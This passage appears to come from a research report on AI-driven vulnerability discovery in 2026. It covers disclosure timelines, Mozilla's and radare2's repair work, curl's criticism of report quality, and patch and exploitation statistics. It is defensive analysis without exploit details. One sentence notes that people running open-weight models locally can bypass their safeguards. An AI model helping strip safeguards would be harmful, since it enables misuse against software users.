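An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, better marks the end of the head start. CAISI points out that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

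The first close match came sooner. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well in June as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February, a gap of four months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese models, but the timing fits the gap AISI measured.

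If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The first partners had a few weeks more because they started before the announcement. The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most 87 days, less than the old 90-day disclosure period.

The head start was useful to the large software companies in the first group but probably too short for many of the power, water and healthcare organisations in the second. In the Zero Day Initiative's records, the median repair took between 96 and 119 days, depending on the year. A vendor that found a flaw on 7 April and needed 119 days would have released its patch on 4 August, a little over three weeks before the weights came out. One that found a flaw on 2 June and needed only 96 days would have finished on 6 September, after the release. Vendors may work faster on flaws they find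 themselves, but customers then need time to install the update.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Most of that time may already have passed for attacks at the level of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and each could give vendors another few months to prepare if they get it before attackers have anything comparable.

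## What vendors and maintainers do with the reports

A few months' head start protects people only if vendors use it to fix the flaws reported to them privately. Vendors and maintainers have very different resources for this work. Microsoft has a security response centre, while Larch has only Ines.

### From the private report to the public advisory

Anthropic's report on Larch would probably reach Ines through GitHub. Such a report arrives in the project's security tab and leaves no public trace, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that supports open-source security. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says that more projects are opening this private channel and that researchers are using it "at record scale".

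Ines acknowledges the report, perhaps with a one-line reply. She then installs the version it names and opens Claude's photograph to see whether Larch fails. If it does, she looks for the cause, writes a fix or reworks the attached patch, and checks the rest of Larch for the same mistake. Before she releases a new version, she tests that Claude's photograph no longer makes Larch fail and that ordinary photographs still open. Finally, she writes the public advisory. To do that, she has to find which old change introduced the flaw, so that Northgate can tell whether its copy has it.

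A large vendor takes the same steps but divides them among its staff, so one team can test a repair while another reproduces the next report. Ines does everything herself, so each report has to wait until she finishes the one before. Her one advantage is that she can release a new version the same evening, while a company with hundreds of millions of users has to be much surer that its update won't break anything.

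### Firefox

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the best-documented case at a large vendor. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first tested Claude Opus 4.6 by having it reproduce old Firefox flaws. The model might have remembered some of those from training, so the team then had it search the current version. Within twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory error in the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. One Anthropic researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate virtual machine, and then two others did the same. The team sent Mozilla a report only after these checks, and included a patch that Claude had written.

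While the team was checking and submitting that flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher got in touch, discussed a few more checked findings with the team, and encouraged it to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla wrote its own patches and released most of them in Firefox 148.

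Mozilla could accept unchecked findings because it already had staff and machines for sorting crashes. It also soon stopped depending on Anthropic's searches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) recounts that after repairing the first batch in February, its engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing systems. Each copy of the model searched one file and had to produce a test that triggered the suspected flaw. The engineers also had to connect the harness to their existing work so they could remove duplicates, track each flaw, and test and release the repair. When Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview, it used the new model in the same system.

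On 21 April Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." That may be true of Firefox, but few defenders can assign 100 people to fixing bugs.

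Mozilla also saved time by not trying to prove that attackers could use each flaw. It rates a flaw high if it causes certain kinds of crash, and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. The 180 high ratings therefore don't mean 180 working attacks. Most attackers would also need a way out of the browser's sandbox.

### radare2

radare2 is an open-source tool for taking finished programs apart to see how they work. It has more than a million lines of code, and a single person maintains it as a hobby. The maintainer, pancake (2026), explains in *Myths in R2Land* that the project had already been through years of fuzzing and other automated checks. Early in 2026 pancake had also used OpenAI's Daybreak and fixed every bug it turned up.

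In October pancake, the maintainer of radare2, had a coding agent fill in the application for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 reports by email, could test every one, and spotted no false positives. But radare2's rules require any known vulnerability to be fixed and published within 24 hours, so pancake would have had to handle about one every four minutes.

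pancake asked NowSecure, the security company where the maintainer works, for a couple of weeks to deal with the reports, and fixed about 200 in four days with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model. The attached patches often needed rework. Some removed the symptom but not the cause, and others overlooked a design decision or left similar bugs in nearby code. As 1Password's tests also suggested, a correct report can come with a poor repair.

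Following up on one report could also uncover four more bugs, and the original 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Writing the advisories took so much effort that pancake built a separate program to manage them.

The repair figures overstate radare2's efficiency relative to Mozilla's. One person made 200 repairs to radare2 in four days, while a hundred people at Mozilla made 271 over about two months. But Mozilla's staff had to test every repair and ship it to hundreds of millions of people, and the four days at radare2 don't cover all the advisory work. The radare2 flaws may also have been simpler, and pancake's employer, which was in the security business, could spare the time. If Ines had to repair 372 flaws in Larch at one an evening, she would need just over a year.

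### Who sets the pace

Under Anthropic's ordinary process, the company decides when to check a finding and when to report it, and the disclosure period starts with the report. OSS Scanner, which opened on 8 October, gives maintainers more say. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as an optional fast track in which maintainers receive the model's reports without waiting for a person to review them.

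Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker and how to rate severity, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Projects can also pause the reports or leave the service. The unchecked reports have no mandatory 90-day deadline, but a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms a finding and tells the maintainer. Anthropic set those terms before it cut its deadlines in November.

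A maintainer in the programme therefore chooses when to repair a flaw, but has less control over how many reports arrive at once. Anthropic sends the results of the first scan in one bundle and decides how often to scan again, based partly on how widely used the project is. If Ines joined, she could pause the service after the first email, but by then she might already know about hundreds of flaws. She would have no deadline, but she might well feel obliged to deal with them.

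Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious reports. This condition is reasonable, but it means the service does little for the projects under the most strain. Maintainers who use it also have to check the reports themselves, which firms paid by Anthropic would otherwise do. This may be worthwhile for maintainers with time to spare, because they learn about flaws that would otherwise wait in Anthropic's queue for months.

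How much maintainers benefit from the reports depends on their quality. Penetration testers examined 97 findings, all rated high or critical, that an early version of the scanner had produced in 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but now considered Anthropic's reports, even the unchecked ones, as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued a working exploit, because an engineer can use it to verify the flaw immediately.

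### Maintainers who object

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, was less impressed. In May Anthropic's model had presented five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and after hours of checking the project accepted one, of low severity. A colleague nevertheless enrolled curl in OSS Scanner in late October. On 5 November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict on the 45:

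| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something to repair, close to the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms judged valid. Only 11% of the reports described what the curl project considers a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but that bugs were far too readily called vulnerabilities. Anthropic had, however, rated 44 of the reports low severity and one medium, so it hadn't presented them as emergencies.

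The verdict also reflects curl's standards, which have recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The project might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier. Mozilla, by contrast, assumes that certain crashes are exploitable. Stenberg's other complaints don't depend on how a project defines a vulnerability: the reports were too long, most repairs still took human effort, and the bugs were often ones that no user had ever run into. By 18 November the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

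The problem extends beyond curl. In September Garrity compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. An exaggerated rating can lead Ines to spend an evening on a minor bug while a worse one waits.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in its public bug list. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) links this change to the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) urges other projects to do something similar because they are "drowning" in vulnerability reports. Public reports let strangers help fix a flaw and save maintainers the work of keeping it secret. Attackers can read them too, which matters little for a trivial flaw but could matter a great deal if the finder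 has underrated a serious one.

In May, Anthropic said that several other maintainers had told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down its reports so they had time to design patches.

Many of the reports probably also repeated one another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) cites Anthropic's 8 October statement that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted findings in bulk. By November, Anthropic counted 3,225 direct reports after removing many duplicates. The ledger then listed 1,654 duplicates, which would bring the total to 4,879. If these are the same reports Anthropic mentioned in October, about a third of what those maintainers received described a bug that Anthropic had also reported separately.

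### Patch volumes at large vendors

Large vendors have released far more security patches in 2026 than before. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company attributes the volume to language models. Microsoft had warned in the spring that its number of patches would "continue trending larger for some time".

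Anthropic's May update gives figures for other partners in Project Glasswing. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples to promote its programme, so they may not be typical. The Cloudflare figure also doesn't show how many of the bugs were fixed.

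AI developers' red teams can't take credit for all of this. Language models are available to a vendor's own engineers and to independent researchers, and fuzzing still finds flaws as well. Mozilla is unusually helpful here because it divided up its 423 repairs in April:

| Where the bugs came from | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
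| Other bugs found inside Mozilla | 111 |

Mozilla found roughly a third of the last group with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third by other techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's staff ran the model in all these searches. Anthropic's red team got direct credit for three CVEs that month, from reports it had sent earlier. The red team had shown Mozilla what the model could do, and Mozilla then did most of the searching and all of the repairs.

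Most of the increase in publicly catalogued vulnerabilities also seems to come from people outside Anthropic. Alpha-Omega cites a count of 88,601 new CVEs from January to 29 October 2026, up 125% on the same period of 2025. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. That understates Anthropic's part, because one CVE can cover many bugs. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 bugs that its own staff had found in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. But Anthropic's share could be much larger than 0.5% and still account for less than half of the increase.

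### How many reported flaws get repaired

Anthropic's totals for its open-source work make it possible to follow the outcome of its own reports. The August figures come from the update that Garrity analysed in September, and the number of reports for that month is an estimate from the ledger:

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
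|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| 26 August | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71%) and patched the flaws described in 629 (12%). Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgement, even "I'll look at this after the holidays." It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a repair, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. A flaw in Larch would therefore count as patched even if no picture frame had installed the update.

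The share of reports with a patch rose from 6% in May to about 18% in August and then fell to 12%. Maintainers kept releasing patches at nearly the same rate, a little over three a day from May to August and about three a day after that, but the number of reports rose from about seven a day to about 41. Anthropic's removal of duplicates makes these rates approximate, but it can hardly account for such a large increase in reports.

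VulnCheck's much-quoted figure of 217 comes from the last column. Garrity compared it with all 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". But Anthropic hadn't sent most of those candidates to anyone, so maintainers had no chance to fix them. It is fairer to compare fixes with the 5,087 reports, and 629 is the better count of fixes.

Anthropic doesn't explain why its two counts of repairs differ by 412. One likely reason is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only after revealing it, which would leave recently patched flaws out of the lower count. The ledger hides a project's name until the time for disclosure has passed, and in September Garrity could see the project names for all 202 "fixed" entries. But Anthropic already knew of 421 patches in August, and at least 204 of them still weren't marked as fixed in November, though the 45-day wait after those patches had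 ended by 10 October. Garrity suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully enough. Late updates could also explain the gap, as could patched flaws that later turned out to be duplicates.

### Whether discovery is outrunning repair

Garrity's broader criticism is that Anthropic finds flaws much faster than anyone repairs them and leaves the work to volunteers. One reply is that repairs take time. More than half of the 5,087 reports were less than ten weeks old on 2 November, and maintainers may still patch many of those flaws. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, and an average over finished repairs leaves out the other 455.

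Delay can't explain all of the gap either. The 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, which is very unlikely, only 39% of the reports would have had a patch. That share would be somewhat higher if some of the reports were duplicates.

Another reply is that maintainers repair some flaws without announcing it. The curl project, for example, treated 36 reports as ordinary bugs, which projects fix without publishing security advisories. Anthropic has to search for unannounced repairs with Claude and expects to miss some. These repairs are a good reason not to judge the programme by its CVEs, but they are a weaker objection to the 12%, because Anthropic's count of 629 already includes the ones it has found.

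Cornelißen adds that Anthropic's ledger doesn't include repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. This is the strongest reply. The 271 repairs in Firefox 150 alone outnumber all the "fixed" entries in the ledger. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to companies repairing their own code, without having to coordinate with volunteers. But most early-access partners haven't published repair totals, so outsiders can't tell how many of their 10,000 or more serious findings they have fixed.

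Volunteer projects clearly aren't fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are found, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". The evidence of a backlog is much thinner for large companies, and Mozilla's record suggests that a well-staffed vendor can keep up. Anthropic's own totals are enough to support this distinction between volunteer projects and large companies without relying on Garrity and Cornelißen, who both sell products in this area.

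More careful checking might improve the repair rate. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project, KIberschutz, has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have repaired 80% of them. Cornelißen credits checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. KIberschutz has sent an average of eight reports per project and Anthropic between seven and eight, so volume alone may not explain the difference in repair rates. But 15 projects are a small sample, and some of Anthropic's batches, such as the one radare2 received, were larger than its average.

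### Whether attackers used the flaws

VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found only two of them on its own list of flaws that attackers have used. One was a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in.

Garrity sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the result would look much the same if private reporting had worked and most users had installed the patches before attackers tried to exploit the flaws. The result also covers only public flaws. If criminals were using one of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported but not made public, VulnCheck would have no way to connect the attack to Anthropic's report.

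More of the 442 may still be attacked. In VulnCheck's earlier figures, the first attack often came months after disclosure, and many of Anthropic's CVEs haven't been public for that long.
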